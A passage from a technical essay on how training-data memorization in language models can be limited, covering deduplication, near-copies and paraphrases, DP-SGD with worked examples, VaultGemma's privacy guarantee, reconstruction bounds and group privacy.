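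Enlarging the corpus may not dilute hazardous information that is spread across the web. In the experiment, the researchers held the number of copies fixed while the corpus grew fivefold, but a developer who collects five times as much of the web will probably also collect more copies of such information. Dilution should work for item A, the code that appears in one training sequence, provided the additional text does not contain it. It should do little for item C, because a larger crawl also brings in more algebra textbooks.

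Memorization also depended on when the inserted texts appeared in training. Wei and colleagues trained six more 1-billion-parameter models, each with all the insertions in one half or one quarter of training. When the insertions came only in the first quarter, the finished model showed no sign of having memorized them, though copies saved earlier in training showed that it had learned some of the texts and then lost them. When the insertions came only in the last quarter, the model memorized more than when they were spread evenly. Wei and colleagues therefore suggest putting sensitive data early in training.

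Earlier work on Pythia found that a sequence's position in training made no difference to whether the model memorized it. This may be compatible with the results of Wei and colleagues, who moved all the copies of a passage together. In an ordinary shuffled corpus, the copies are scattered throughout training, so the position of one reveals little about the others. A developer who knows which texts are hazardous enough to put first could leave them out, so ordering is more useful for material that a developer wants to train on but does not want the model to recite, such as copyrighted books. A model that shows no sign of a text under a few tests may still retain traces of it.

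At the same number of copies, the 8-billion-parameter models memorized more than the 1-billion-parameter models on every task, and their memorization became measurable with fewer copies. This makes it hard to apply a safe number of copies from one model to another, and it makes a trial run with a small model a poor guide to what a larger one will memorize. Biderman and colleagues found that the smallest Pythia model memorized less than 20 percent of the sequences that the 12-billion-parameter model memorized. Even a 6.9-billion-parameter model missed about a fifth of them.

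### Copies that are not quite the same

Deduplication is less reassuring because models can retain text without seeing several identical copies of it. Shilov and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning a 1.3-billion-parameter model (training it further) on a small dataset of 100 public-domain books. They inserted ten versions of a synthetic 100-token passage into each book. They measured memorization by membership inference, which uses a model's behaviour to decide whether a text was in its training data. The score is the probability that the test ranks a passage from the training data above one that was not in it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

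The average score was 0.90 with ten exact copies and 0.59 with one. When the researchers kept one original and changed four random tokens in each of the other nine, the score was 0.87. The model had memorized the passage nearly as well as it did from ten exact copies, although a program that only counted exact copies of the whole passage would have found one. With 32 tokens changed in each of the nine, about a third of the passage, the score was still 0.68.

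*The mosaic memory of large language models* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2026), a later paper by the same researchers, extends this to four models from different developers. It measures how much a near-copy adds to memorization as a fraction of what an exact copy adds. A near-copy with 10 of its 100 tokens replaced added between 0.60 and 0.65 times as much as an exact copy. With half the tokens replaced, it added between 0.13 and 0.19 times as much. The models could even link fragments when the researchers inserted irrelevant words between them.

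Shilov and colleagues then looked for near-copies in SlimPajama, a dataset of 627 billion tokens whose creators had removed almost half of the original text through document-level deduplication. They picked 100 passages that still occurred about 1,000 times each, scanned 5 percent of the dataset and extrapolated. A typical passage had roughly 4,000 further near-copies within 14 edits, and over 20,000 within 50 edits. Some came from Wikipedia articles about French communes that used the same wording with different names filled in. Removing exact 50-token matches would eliminate many of the near-copies, but about 2,500 per passage would remain within 20 edits. These passages are not representative of the dataset, since the researchers chose ones with many exact copies. A rare hazardous detail would have far fewer near-copies, though a few might be enough for a model to memorize it.

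Paraphrases are a harder case because two good experiments appear to disagree about them. Shilov and colleagues had three language models reword their test passages, and found that a paraphrase added only 0.13 to 0.34 times as much to memorization as an exact copy. Paraphrases that shared more words with the original added more. They conclude that this kind of memorization depends mainly on overlapping words and only slightly on meaning. This evidence suggests that deduplication could ignore paraphrases without losing much.

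Wei and colleagues, however, trained versions of their models on differently worded biographies of each invented person instead of identical copies. These models could still supply the personal details. When the researchers gave only a person's name, which is the hardest form of the test, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases did better at high numbers of copies than the one trained on exact repetitions. Seeing a fact in many different sentences apparently made it easier for the model to retrieve the fact from a new question. (The effect did not extend to everything. A model trained on paraphrased exam questions failed to answer the original questions.)

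The two experiments differ mainly in what they measured. Shilov and colleagues tested whether a model recognized one particular wording, and there is no strong reason to expect that reading other wordings would help with that. Wei and colleagues asked the model for the fact. Shilov and colleagues also used smaller models and trained them further instead of from scratch, and they acknowledge that larger models might rely more on meaning. The biography experiment is the better guide for hazardous knowledge, where the fact matters more than the wording that copyright protects, because a dangerous quantity is useful however it is phrased. Its results suggest that ten descriptions of a procedure in different words could be worse than ten identical ones, and deduplication is less likely to remove paraphrases than any other kind of copy.

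### What happens to the ten copies of item B

The effect of deduplication on item B, the 12-digit code in ten training sequences, depends on the text around the code. The table shows how many of ten pages with the code would still contain it after each procedure, again assuming one token per digit.

| How the ten pages are related | Exact matching (50 tokens) | MinHash | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
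| Identical long pages | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One template, with a different name every few words | 10 | 1 if similar enough | probably 1 |
| Different articles that share one 100-token passage containing the code | 1 | 10 | probably 10 |
| The same page, freely reworded each time | probably 10 | probably 10 | perhaps 1 |
| Unrelated texts that each quote the code | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The last row is the most troublesome. A forum post, a news story and a product manual may share only a twelve-digit code, which is far below the 50-token threshold and a negligible part of each document's overall meaning. Lowering the threshold to 12 tokens would catch the code but also delete many ordinary phrases. Shilov and colleagues expect serious drawbacks even at 20 tokens, because cutting passages out of documents can make the documents incoherent and waste valuable data. A developer could search for the code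 directly only if they already knew it.

Near-copies also make the count misleading. Suppose ten pages describe the code in passages that differ in a tenth of their tokens, and a program counts them as ten unique passages. By the measure in the 2026 paper, the nine variants are equivalent to between five and six exact copies of the original passage. But the code is the same in all ten, so for the code alone the variants may well be equivalent to nine exact copies.

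Deduplication does nothing to stop a model from learning item A, which has no duplicates, and very little to stop it from learning item C. Some of the 20,000 documents that explain item C are copies, but most are by different people, and removing a few thousand would leave a capable model with more than enough to learn the method. Embedding-based removal with a very loose threshold might remove more of them, but it would also thin out every other well-covered subject and still leave at least one explanation of item C.

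Deduplication therefore removes copies, but nobody knows exactly how many. Lee and colleagues warn that it is not sufficient for sensitive material such as bank passwords and medical records, which should never be in the training data. Kandpal and colleagues consider it necessary even for developers who train with differential privacy, because the small effects of near-duplicates add up. Even if deduplication left only one copy of item B, ordinary training would not limit how much the model could learn from that copy.

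## Training with differential privacy and bounding a single copy

In ordinary training, a single passage can have a gradient of any size, and nothing hides its effect on the parameters. DP-SGD, the standard private training algorithm, limits the size of each passage's gradient and then adds noise to mask it. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) gave the algorithm the form developers still use.

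DP-SGD adds noise at every training step, rather than once to the finished parameters, because it is much easier to limit one record's effect in a single step. Nobody can calculate precisely how much the finished parameters depend on any one record, so a developer who added noise only at the end would have to assume the worst case and add so much that the model would be useless.

### One step of DP-SGD

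Each step works as follows:

1. Draw a random batch, including each record independently with the same small probability $q$.
2. Compute a separate gradient $g_j$ for each record in the batch.
3. Clip each gradient: if it is longer than a fixed limit $C$, shrink it to length $C$ without changing its direction.
4. Add up the clipped gradients.
5. Add random noise to every coordinate of the sum, from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma C$.
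6. Divide by the expected batch size $B$ and move the parameters a short way in the opposite direction.

As a formula, with $\eta$ again standing for the size of the step:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \frac{\eta}{B} \left( \sum_{j \in \text{batch}} \frac{g_j}{\max(1, \lVert g_j \rVert / C)} + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I) \right)$$

The number $\sigma$ is the noise multiplier. Many developers also clip gradients in ordinary training to keep it stable, but they can clip the average gradient for the whole batch. That does not limit the influence of any particular record, so DP-SGD has to clip each record's gradient before averaging.

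Suppose $C$ and $\sigma$ are both 1, the model has two parameters, and the batch contains three records, one of which includes item A, the 12-digit code.

| Record | Gradient | Length | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary sentence | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | (0.3, 0.4) |
| Another ordinary sentence | (0.6, 0) | 0.6 | (0.6, 0) |
| The passage with item A | (−6, 8) | 10 | (−0.6, 0.8) |

The third gradient is long because the model gave a low probability to the random digits. Without clipping, the sum would be (−5.1, 8.4), nearly all of it from item A. Clipping changes the sum to (0.3, 1.2). If the noise is (0.5, −0.9), the noisy sum is (0.8, 0.3). The program divides this by three and, with a step size of 0.1, changes the parameters by about (−0.027, −0.010).

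An observer who sees the noisy sum and knows the two ordinary sentences may want to find out whether the passage with item A was in the batch. Without that passage, the clipped sum would have been (0.9, 0.4), and noise of (−0.1, −0.1) would have produced the same result. That noise is about 1.7 times as likely as the noise actually added, (0.5, −0.9), so the observer has slight evidence that the passage was absent, although it was present. Abadi and colleagues define the privacy loss as the logarithm of the result's likelihood with the passage divided by its likelihood without it. Here the loss is −0.52, which is negative because the result was less likely with the passage. Different noise could have given the observer stronger evidence that the passage was present.

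The example also shows why the algorithm needs both clipping and noise. An unclipped gradient of length 10 would stand out against noise of size 1. If there were no noise, the observer could subtract the two known gradients and recover the third.

In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) tested clipping on its own. They fine-tuned four small models on 75,000 ordinary examples, plus 800 email addresses and phone numbers that each appeared between 1 and 50 times, then prompted the models with the text that preceded each address or number. With neither clipping nor noise, LLaMA-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B reproduced at least half of the values that had appeared ten times. Clipping raised the number of copies needed to reach that rate to 50 for the LLaMA model and 20 for the Gemma model. A third model, Gemma-3-1B, needed 50 copies with or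 without clipping. With noise added as well, at $\varepsilon = 5$, none of the models reproduced any of the values, even at 50 copies.

*The Secret Sharer* found that private training kept exposure low even when the noise was negligible. Clipping alone may be enough in practice to stop a small network from memorizing one inserted sentence, but it is less dependable when the same secret recurs, and without noise it provides no privacy guarantee.

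### Adding up the steps

A training run has many thousands of steps, and each one reveals a little more about the data. The developer has to add up the privacy loss from every step to find the privacy guarantee for the finished model.

Random sampling reduces the total privacy loss. A record that is not in a batch has no influence on that step, and an observer does not know which records the program drew. If a step is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-private with respect to the batch, and each record has probability $q$ of being in the batch, the step is roughly $(q\varepsilon, q\delta)$-private with respect to the whole dataset, at least when $\varepsilon$ is no greater than 1. If each record has a 1 percent chance of being in the batch, both parameters are therefore about a hundred times smaller for that step.

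This argument depends on the program drawing each record independently. Abadi and colleagues noted that, for efficiency, programs usually shuffle the data and cut it into equal batches, which is not quite what their proof assumes. Google's engineers also began with uniform batches when they developed VaultGemma, but Sinha and McKenna report that they switched to independent sampling to get the best guarantee for the least noise. Independent sampling produces batches of varying size, which are awkward for the hardware, so the engineers padded small batches with blanks and dropped records from large ones. The padding took up less than 2 percent of each batch.

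The calculation that adds up the loss is known as a privacy accountant. The crudest version adds together the worst case for every step. This exaggerates badly, because the privacy loss is random, as in the toy example, and a run in which every step goes as badly as possible is extraordinarily unlikely. The moments accountant, which Abadi and colleagues invented, does better by tracking how the loss varies. For each step it computes

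$$\alpha(\lambda) = \ln \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\lambda \cdot \text{privacy loss}}\right]$$

for a range of values of $\lambda$, taking the worst case over all pairs of neighbouring datasets. These quantities simply add up from step to step. At the end, the developer picks an $\varepsilon$, and the corresponding $\delta$ is the smallest value of $e^{\alpha(\lambda) - \lambda\varepsilon}$, where $\alpha(\lambda)$ is now the total. In effect, $\delta$ allows for the small chance that the accumulated loss turns out greater than $\varepsilon$.

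For 10,000 steps with $q = 0.01$, $\sigma = 4$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, the best earlier method gave $\varepsilon \approx 9.34$, and the moments accountant gave 1.26. The moments accountant gave a tighter bound on the privacy loss of the same training procedure.

As a rule of thumb, $\varepsilon$ is proportional to $q\sqrt{T}/\sigma$, where $T$ is the number of steps. Training for four times as long only doubles $\varepsilon$, and halving the sampling probability halves it. The survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a later accountant that extends the moments method to other kinds of noise and another based on the central limit theorem. For VaultGemma, Google used an accountant that numerically approximates the entire distribution of the privacy loss. The rule of thumb would have been misleading there, because it requires more noise relative to the sampling probability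 than VaultGemma had.

### VaultGemma

The technical report by Sinha, McKenna and their team gives enough detail to work out how VaultGemma's protection arises. The last three rows of the table follow from the others, assuming the 13 trillion training tokens filled sequences of 1,024 tokens each.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Parameters | 1 billion |
| Privacy unit | a sequence of 1,024 tokens |
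| Training steps | 100,000 |
| Expected batch size | 517,989 sequences |
| Noise multiplier $\sigma$ | 0.614 |
| $\varepsilon$ | at most 2.0 |
| $\delta$ | at most $1.1 \times 10^{-10}$ |
| Number of sequences | about 12.7 billion |
| Chance that a given sequence is in a given batch | about 1 in 24,500 |
| Expected number of times the program uses each sequence | about 4 |

A noise multiplier of 0.614 is low, meaning that the noise in any one direction is typically smaller than the largest contribution a sequence can make. If an observer knew which batch might contain a given sequence, the noise would hide that sequence rather poorly. Most of the protection comes from sampling, since a given sequence takes part in only about four of the 100,000 steps.

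Training still works despite the noise because the batches are so large. The noise affects a billion coordinates at once, so its total length is about $0.614 \times \sqrt{10^9}$, or 19,000, times the limit $C$. This is far larger than the gradient of any one sequence, which has a length of at most $C$. But half a million gradients that all pointed the same way could add up to more than 500,000 times $C$, and the noise would be only about 4 percent of that. Real gradients agree far less than this, but the calculation shows why a model trained this way can learn grammar but hardly anything from a single page.

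The program that assembled the sequences packed short documents together and cut long ones into pieces. About 1 percent of the time, a cut would split a 12-digit code like the one in item A across two records. The guarantee also has a small gap because the model's tokens came from an existing tokenizer that Google had not built with DP. This gap does not affect item A, because the tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, so the code could not have become a token of its own.

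The value of $\delta$ is more questionable. It should be far below $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of records. With 12.7 billion sequences, $1/n$ is about $7.9 \times 10^{-11}$, and VaultGemma's $\delta$ is slightly above that. On its own, the stated guarantee would permit an algorithm that publishes a random record in full, though DP-SGD does not behave that way. As Abadi and colleagues point out, an algorithm with normally distributed noise satisfies infinitely many combinations of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ at once, so a developer can also quote a larger $\varepsilon$ with a smaller $\delta$ for the same training run.

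Google also tested VaultGemma for memorization. The team took about a million samples from across the training data, gave the model 50 tokens from each, and compared its continuation with the next 50. VaultGemma produced no exact matches, and none within an edit distance of 10 percent. Every version of Gemma trained without DP produced some, though newer versions produced fewer.

Finding no memorization in a million samples is good evidence that the training worked as intended. VaultGemma used Gemma 2's data, filters, design and training recipe, so the improvements that reduced memorization in later Gemma models cannot explain the result. Its small size might account for part of the difference from larger models. The test also does not rule out rare exceptions. If the samples were representative, the true rate would be below about 3 in a million with 95 percent confidence, which could still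 amount to some 38,000 of the 12.7 billion sequences. The privacy proof is therefore more useful than the test when the concern is a single dangerous detail.

No developer appears to have released a larger privately pretrained model since then. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, 2026), a talk at a USENIX conference in June, still used VaultGemma as the example of DP at production scale, and Noor and colleagues chose it as their privately pretrained model that November. Some company may have trained a larger one without announcing it, but the public evidence for private pretraining comes from a model with one billion parameters.

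### The bound for item A

Sinha and McKenna explain the guarantee in terms of facts. They write that if a fact occurs in only one sequence, VaultGemma "essentially does not know that fact", and its answers will be statistically similar to those of a model never trained on the sequence. If many sequences contain the fact, the model will generally be able to provide it.

For item A, one can put a number on "essentially". A model that never saw the code would output it with a probability of about $10^{-12}$. The definition of DP covers anything a person might do with the finished model, including asking it for the code, so the probability for VaultGemma is at most

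$$e^2 \times 10^{-12} + 1.1 \times 10^{-10} \approx 1.2 \times 10^{-10}$$

or about one in 8.5 billion, whatever the prompt.

About 94 percent of this bound comes from $\delta$. The $\varepsilon$ part is only $7.4 \times 10^{-12}$, so the true limit is probably lower, and a different combination of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ for the same training run might show it. If the attacker can make many guesses, the $\varepsilon$ part grows while the $\delta$ term stays at $1.1 \times 10^{-10}$. For example, someone who could test codes on a lock might collect a million different ones from the model. A model that never saw item A would include the right code with a probability of one in a million, and VaultGemma's limit would be about 7.4 in a million, with almost none of it from $\delta$.

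The bound is this low mainly because the code is so hard to guess, and some real dangerous details are much easier to guess. An exact setting with many digits might resemble item A, but a choice between three common solvents would not, and a model that knows a lot of chemistry may find the answer without the document. Before relying on the bound, a developer would have to estimate how well a model trained without the record would do, and make sure that there is only one record. Even one web page can produce more than one record, since Google sampled some documents more than once.

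### When a large ε is still enough

DP was designed to hide whether a record was in the dataset, which requires a small $\varepsilon$. This matters in a medical database, where a patient's presence may be enough to reveal an illness. But nobody is harmed by learning that a certain chemistry manual was in the training data. The danger with hazardous knowledge is that someone could extract the manual's contents from the model. Extraction is much harder for an attacker than detecting that the manual was present, and preventing it may require much less noise.

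Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, worked out how much noise is needed to limit the reconstruction of a training record. They assume an attacker who has the model's parameters, knows the training algorithm and every training record except one, and tries to reconstruct the missing record. Let $\kappa$ be the best chance of success from guessing without looking at the model. A training algorithm is reconstruction robust, with limit $\gamma$, if no attack that uses the model can succeed with a probability above $\gamma$.

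The developer defines success as recovering whatever would be harmful, which can be less than the entire record. For item A, success would mean getting all twelve digits right, even if the surrounding text is wrong. The probability is an average over the secrets the attacker considers possible beforehand, so $\kappa$ has to reflect what a real attacker might know.

If $\delta = 0$, the limit is $\gamma = \kappa e^{\varepsilon}$. At $\varepsilon = 10$, which many people would regard as weak privacy, an attacker's chances can rise by a factor of about 22,000. For item A, they can rise from one in a trillion to about one in 45 million. A large $\varepsilon$ can still prevent reconstruction when the attacker starts with very little information, because a large multiple of a tiny probability can still be small. Balle and colleagues show that this applies generally to records made up of many unpredictable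 numbers. Roughly, the chance of a good reconstruction shrinks exponentially as the records get longer, as long as $\varepsilon$ grows more slowly than their length.

DP-SGD has a $\delta$ above zero, so it needs a slightly different calculation. Balle and colleagues use Rényi DP, a variant that limits an average of the probability ratio raised to a power $\alpha$, instead of limiting the ratio itself. If the Rényi budget at $\alpha$ is $\varepsilon_\alpha$, they prove that

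$$\gamma = (\kappa e^{\varepsilon_\alpha})^{(\alpha - 1)/\alpha}$$

When every step uses the whole dataset (full-batch training), $\varepsilon_\alpha = \alpha T / 2\sigma^2$. The developer may choose any $\alpha$ above 1, and the one that gives the lowest limit is the square root of $\ln(1/\kappa)$ divided by $T/2\sigma^2$. Substituting this gives

$$\gamma = \exp\left(-\max\left\{0, \sqrt{\ln \tfrac{1}{\kappa}} - \sqrt{\tfrac{T}{2\sigma^2}}\right\}^2\right)$$

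The first square root measures how hard the secret is to guess, and the second measures how much the training reveals. If the second is larger, the limit is 1, which gives no protection.

For item A, $\kappa = 10^{-12}$ and the first square root is 5.26. With 100 steps and $\sigma = 10$, the second is 0.71. The difference is 4.55, its square is 20.7, and $e^{-20.7}$ is about $10^{-9}$. Access to the model could raise the attacker's chance of success a thousandfold, but only to about one in a billion.

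The table applies the formula to other amounts of noise and to secrets that are easier to guess, again for 100 full-batch steps. The values of $\varepsilon$ come from the exact formula for normally distributed noise, with $\delta = 10^{-5}$.

| $\sigma$ | $\varepsilon$ | Random 12-digit code | Random 4-digit number | One of ten candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.4 | 1 in a billion | 0.4% | 52% |
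| 5 | 10 | 4 in 10 million | 7% | 99% |
| 2 | 33 | 5% | no limit | no limit |
| 1 | 92 | no limit | no limit | no limit |

A developer who only cares about protecting random codes could therefore tolerate an $\varepsilon$ of 10, and would get a better model because training would add less noise. But an attacker who has already narrowed the answer to ten candidates would face practically no obstacle. This seems to be a danger with technical knowledge, where an expert can often rule out most of the possibilities.

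In experiments, attacks have failed to reconstruct training data even at values of $\varepsilon$ so large that the theory gives no meaningful guarantee. Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, attacked small image classifiers using the noisy gradients from every training step. The attack only began to recover images well when $\varepsilon$ was between 100 and 1,000 for handwritten digits, and between 1,000 and 10,000 for colour photographs. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* reports a similar result for GPT-2, trained for 15 epochs (passes through the data) on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places. The model could recall facts that appeared once per epoch when it was trained without noise, but not when it was trained with a noise multiplier of only 0.1 ($\varepsilon$ = 1,311).

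Relying on this would be risky. The gradient attack was far more successful at large $\varepsilon$ than the one Balle and colleagues had published a year earlier, and Hayes and colleagues then improved on it with an attack that starts from a list of candidates. A model that withstands today's attacks at $\varepsilon = 1{,}000$ might not withstand next year's, whereas the limits in the table apply to every possible attack.

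### Equal budgets, unequal protection

Hayes and colleagues also derived a tighter limit by working directly with the probability distributions of the noisy gradients. For full-batch training, it comes to

$$\gamma = \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(\kappa) + \frac{\sqrt{T}}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. With 100 steps and $\sigma = 10$, this lowers the limit for one of ten candidates from 52 to 39 percent. It makes less difference to item A, where the limit goes from $1.0 \times 10^{-9}$ to $0.8 \times 10^{-9}$. There is probably little room for further improvement against an attacker who sees every gradient, since the success rate of their best attack on a photograph classifier came very close to the limit.

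They then used the new limit to check whether $\varepsilon$ is a good measure of protection against reconstruction. They fixed the privacy budget at $\varepsilon = 4$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$ and the number of steps at 100, then varied the probability that each record is included in a batch, adjusting the noise to keep the budget the same. The attacker had ten candidates, so a blind guess would be right 10 percent of the time. The limit on the attacker's success was about 20 percent when the sampling probability was 1 percent, and about 35 percent when it was 99 percent. Actual attacks succeeded about 15 and 32 percent of the time in these two cases, so the difference did not come from the way the limit was calculated.

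Each training procedure has a whole curve of $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ pairs, and two procedures can share one pair but differ everywhere else. With rare sampling and little noise, most training runs reveal hardly anything about a record, and a few unlucky ones reveal a lot. With frequent sampling and heavy noise, the leakage is spread more evenly across runs. A pair with $\delta = 10^{-5}$ mostly reflects the unlucky runs, while an attacker choosing between ten candidates benefits from the leakage in typical ones.

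Developers should therefore publish the noise multiplier, sampling probability and number of steps along with $\varepsilon$, so others can work out the limit for the secret they care about. Google published nearly all of this for VaultGemma, but applying the reconstruction results to it is still difficult. The full-batch formula gives no limit because it treats every sequence as if it were in all 100,000 batches. Hayes and colleagues give a version for sampled batches, which they estimate by drawing random outcomes and keeping the most revealing fraction $\kappa$ of them. For item A, that fraction is one in a trillion, so the method would need trillions of draws. The simple limit of $1.2 \times 10^{-10}$ is cruder but easy to calculate.

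### Private fine-tuning

A common alternative is to take a model pretrained without DP and use DP only for fine-tuning. This is useful to a company that wants to adapt a model to its confidential records. Sinha's 2026 talk, for example, describes the aim as protecting specific fine-tuning datasets from extraction. But DP fine-tuning does not limit what the model memorized from hazardous text during pretraining, and pretraining data makes up the vast majority of what a model is trained on.

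The guarantee for differentially private fine-tuning compares two runs that start from the same pretrained model and differ in one fine-tuning record. If the pretrained model already outputs item A half of the time, both runs can produce models that still do so without violating the guarantee. The technical report on VaultGemma warns that calling a model fine-tuned this way "private" can create a false sense of security, particularly if the developer releases the parameters for anyone to probe.

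*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* includes a test of whether the noise added during fine-tuning also damages knowledge the model already had. The researchers fine-tuned the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J with and without DP, then had the resulting models write articles on 250 Wikipedia topics from the pretraining data. They found no significant difference in accuracy. This is unsurprising because they used LoRA, which trains a small set of additional parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. Anyone with the files could remove the additional parameters and recover the pretrained model.

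*Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that overlap between the pretraining and fine-tuning data can undermine privacy despite DP. If item A was in both the web crawl and the company's records, limiting what the model learns from the company's copy is of little use.

Private pretraining has the opposite limitation, because it does not cover data added later. If a user fine-tunes VaultGemma without DP on a document containing item A, the original guarantee does not limit what the model learns from that document. When Noor and colleagues fine-tuned VaultGemma without DP, it revealed fewer than half of the email addresses and phone numbers even at 50 copies, fewer than the other three models did, but that may only mean that VaultGemma learns less readily from new data. The limit on the copy of item A in the pretraining data still survives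 later fine-tuning on other material, because the guarantee covers anything a person does with the finished model.

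## Working out the limit for knowledge found in many documents

VaultGemma's guarantee of $\varepsilon = 2$ covers one training sequence. Item B, the code, appears in ten sequences, and item C, the method, appears in 20,000 documents, so only the weaker guarantee of group privacy applies to them. One can derive this guarantee by adding the records one at a time.

### From one record to many

Let $D_0$ be the training data without any of item B's ten sequences, $D_1$ the same data with one of them, $D_2$ with two, and so on up to $D_{10}$. Each dataset has one more record than the last, so the definition of DP applies to every step in the chain. Let $p_j$ be the probability that a model trained on $D_j$ outputs the code. Then $p_1 \le e^{\varepsilon} p_0 + \delta$ and $p_2 \le e^{\varepsilon} p_1 + \delta$. Putting the first inequality into the second gives

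$$p_2 \le e^{2\varepsilon} p_0 + (1 + e^{\varepsilon})\,\delta$$

Each further record multiplies everything so far by $e^{\varepsilon}$ and adds another $\delta$. After $k$ records, the $\delta$ terms form a geometric series, and the result is

$$p_k \le e^{k\varepsilon} p_0 + \delta \, \frac{e^{k\varepsilon} - 1}{e^{\varepsilon} - 1}$$

A group of $k$ records therefore has a privacy budget of $\varepsilon_k = k\varepsilon$ and $\delta_k = \delta (e^{k\varepsilon} - 1)/(e^{\varepsilon} - 1)$. *Tight Bounds for Differentially Private Anonymized Histograms* (2021) gives the same formula as a standard fact. Some papers use the simpler $\delta_k = k e^{k\varepsilon}\delta$, which is also valid but much looser. For item B, the simpler formula gives a $\delta_k$ of 0.53 instead of 0.0084.

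The table applies the formula to VaultGemma, where $\delta = 1.1 \times 10^{-10}$. The last column assumes that a model trained without the code would output it with probability one in a trillion.

| Records with the code | $\varepsilon_k$ | $\delta_k$ | Limit on the probability of outputting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | $1.1 \times 10^{-10}$ | 1 in 8.5 billion |
| 2 | 4 | $9.2 \times 10^{-10}$ | 1 in a billion |
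| 5 | 10 | $3.8 \times 10^{-7}$ | 1 in 2.5 million |
| 7 | 14 | $2.1 \times 10^{-5}$ | 1 in 46,000 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.0084 | 0.9% |
| 12 | 24 | 0.46 | 48% |
| 13 | 26 | 3.4 | none |

Each extra copy raises the limit roughly sevenfold. At 13 copies, $\delta_k$ is greater than 1, so the bound restricts nothing, since no probability can exceed 1. Even with $\delta = 0$, the bound would restrict nothing at 14 or more copies.

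This rule gives item B a limit of about 0.9 percent, which is weak but not worthless. Item C has no limit because its $\varepsilon_k$ is 40,000.

The number of records can also be larger than the number of documents, since VaultGemma's training set could include one document up to seven times, though most sources contributed a document fewer than three times. In the worst case, item A is in seven records and its limit is 1 in 46,000 instead of 1 in 8.5 billion. If item B's code came from ten documents and the program sampled each of them seven times, item B would be in 70 records, far more than the table covers.

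### Reconstruction with several copies

The limit on reconstruction also weakens quickly. The earlier example had an attacker trying to recover a random 12-digit code after 100 full-batch steps with a noise multiplier $\sigma$ of 10. In full-batch training, every copy takes part in every step. The copies' clipped gradients can all point the same way, so $k$ copies can move the parameters up to $k$ times as far as one copy, while the noise stays the same. This is equivalent to having one record and dividing the noise by $k$. The formula from Balle and colleagues becomes

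$$\gamma_k = \exp\left(-\max\left\{0, \sqrt{\ln \tfrac{1}{\kappa}} - k\sqrt{\tfrac{T}{2\sigma^2}}\right\}^2\right)$$

where $\kappa$ is again the attacker's chance of guessing the code without the model and $T$ is the number of steps. For one copy, the two square roots are 5.26 and 0.71. Five copies raise the second to 3.54, and eight raise it to 5.66, which is more than the first.

The tighter limit that Hayes and colleagues derived changes in the same way, with $k\sqrt{T}/\sigma$ replacing $\sqrt{T}/\sigma$. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) proves the general rule. It measures privacy loss by a single number $\mu$, where telling two neighbouring datasets apart is as hard as telling apart two normal distributions whose means differ by $\mu$. For a group of $k$ records, $\mu$ becomes $k\mu$.

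| Copies of the code | First formula | Tighter limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in a billion | 0.8 in a billion |
| 3 | 1 in 19,000 | 1 in 37,000 |
| 5 | 5% | 2% |
| 7 | 91% | 49% |
| 8 | no limit | 83% |
| 10 | no limit | 99.8% |

The limit was about one in a billion with one copy of the code, but with ten copies there is practically no protection. To restore that limit for item B, the developer would have to raise $\sigma$ from 10 to 100.

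However, full-batch training is the worst case for repeated text because every copy contributes to every update. Language model developers train on random batches, and two copies of a rare passage will rarely be in the same batch.

### Copies that rarely share a batch

The limit from the chain of datasets doesn't reflect this. It is derived only from the finished guarantee for one record, without using any details of the training algorithm, so it has to hold for the worst algorithm that could meet the guarantee. Several researchers have found better limits by analysing the group and the sampling together.

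*Unified Mechanism-Specific Amplification by Subsampling and Group Privacy Amplification* (Schuchardt, Stoian and colleagues, 2024) considers a group of 16 records, with $\sigma = 5$ and a 1 in 1,000 chance of including each record in a batch. The target for the whole group was $\varepsilon = 2$ and $\delta = 10^{-6}$. The chain rule allowed fewer than 100 training steps before the group exceeded this target, while the paper's joint analysis allowed over 1,000. The chain rule was fairly accurate for a single step with heavy noise and rare sampling, but its small errors added up over many steps. *Calibrating Noise for Group Privacy in Subsampled Mechanisms* (2024) reports that a similar analysis reduces the necessary noise by a factor of roughly $m^{0.58}$ for a group of $m$ records, which is a little under 4 for a group of ten, ignoring constants.

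*Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling* (Ganesh, 2024) works out the limit for groups of records under DP-SGD. If each record has probability $q$ of being in a batch, the number of group members in the batch follows a binomial distribution. Each member present can move the sum of gradients by at most the clipping limit $C$. Ganesh works out the distribution of the privacy loss for one such step and combines it over all the steps. Some datasets reach the resulting limit when an observer sees the parameters after every step, so a tighter limit would require more assumptions about the model or the data. Ganesh suspects that the privacy loss would be nearly as large for an observer who sees only the finished model.

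Ganesh tested the method on 2,000 steps with $q = 0.01$ and $\delta = 10^{-6}$. With $\sigma = 1$, Google's standard software, which used the chain rule, gave an infinite $\varepsilon$ for groups of nine or more. This was partly a rounding problem, since the rule requires the guarantee for one record at an extremely small $\delta$. For a group of nine, Ganesh's method gave a finite $\varepsilon$ close to nine times the value for one record. Its $\varepsilon$ grew nearly linearly with group size even when it was about 50, whereas the chain rule's $\varepsilon$ grew exponentially.

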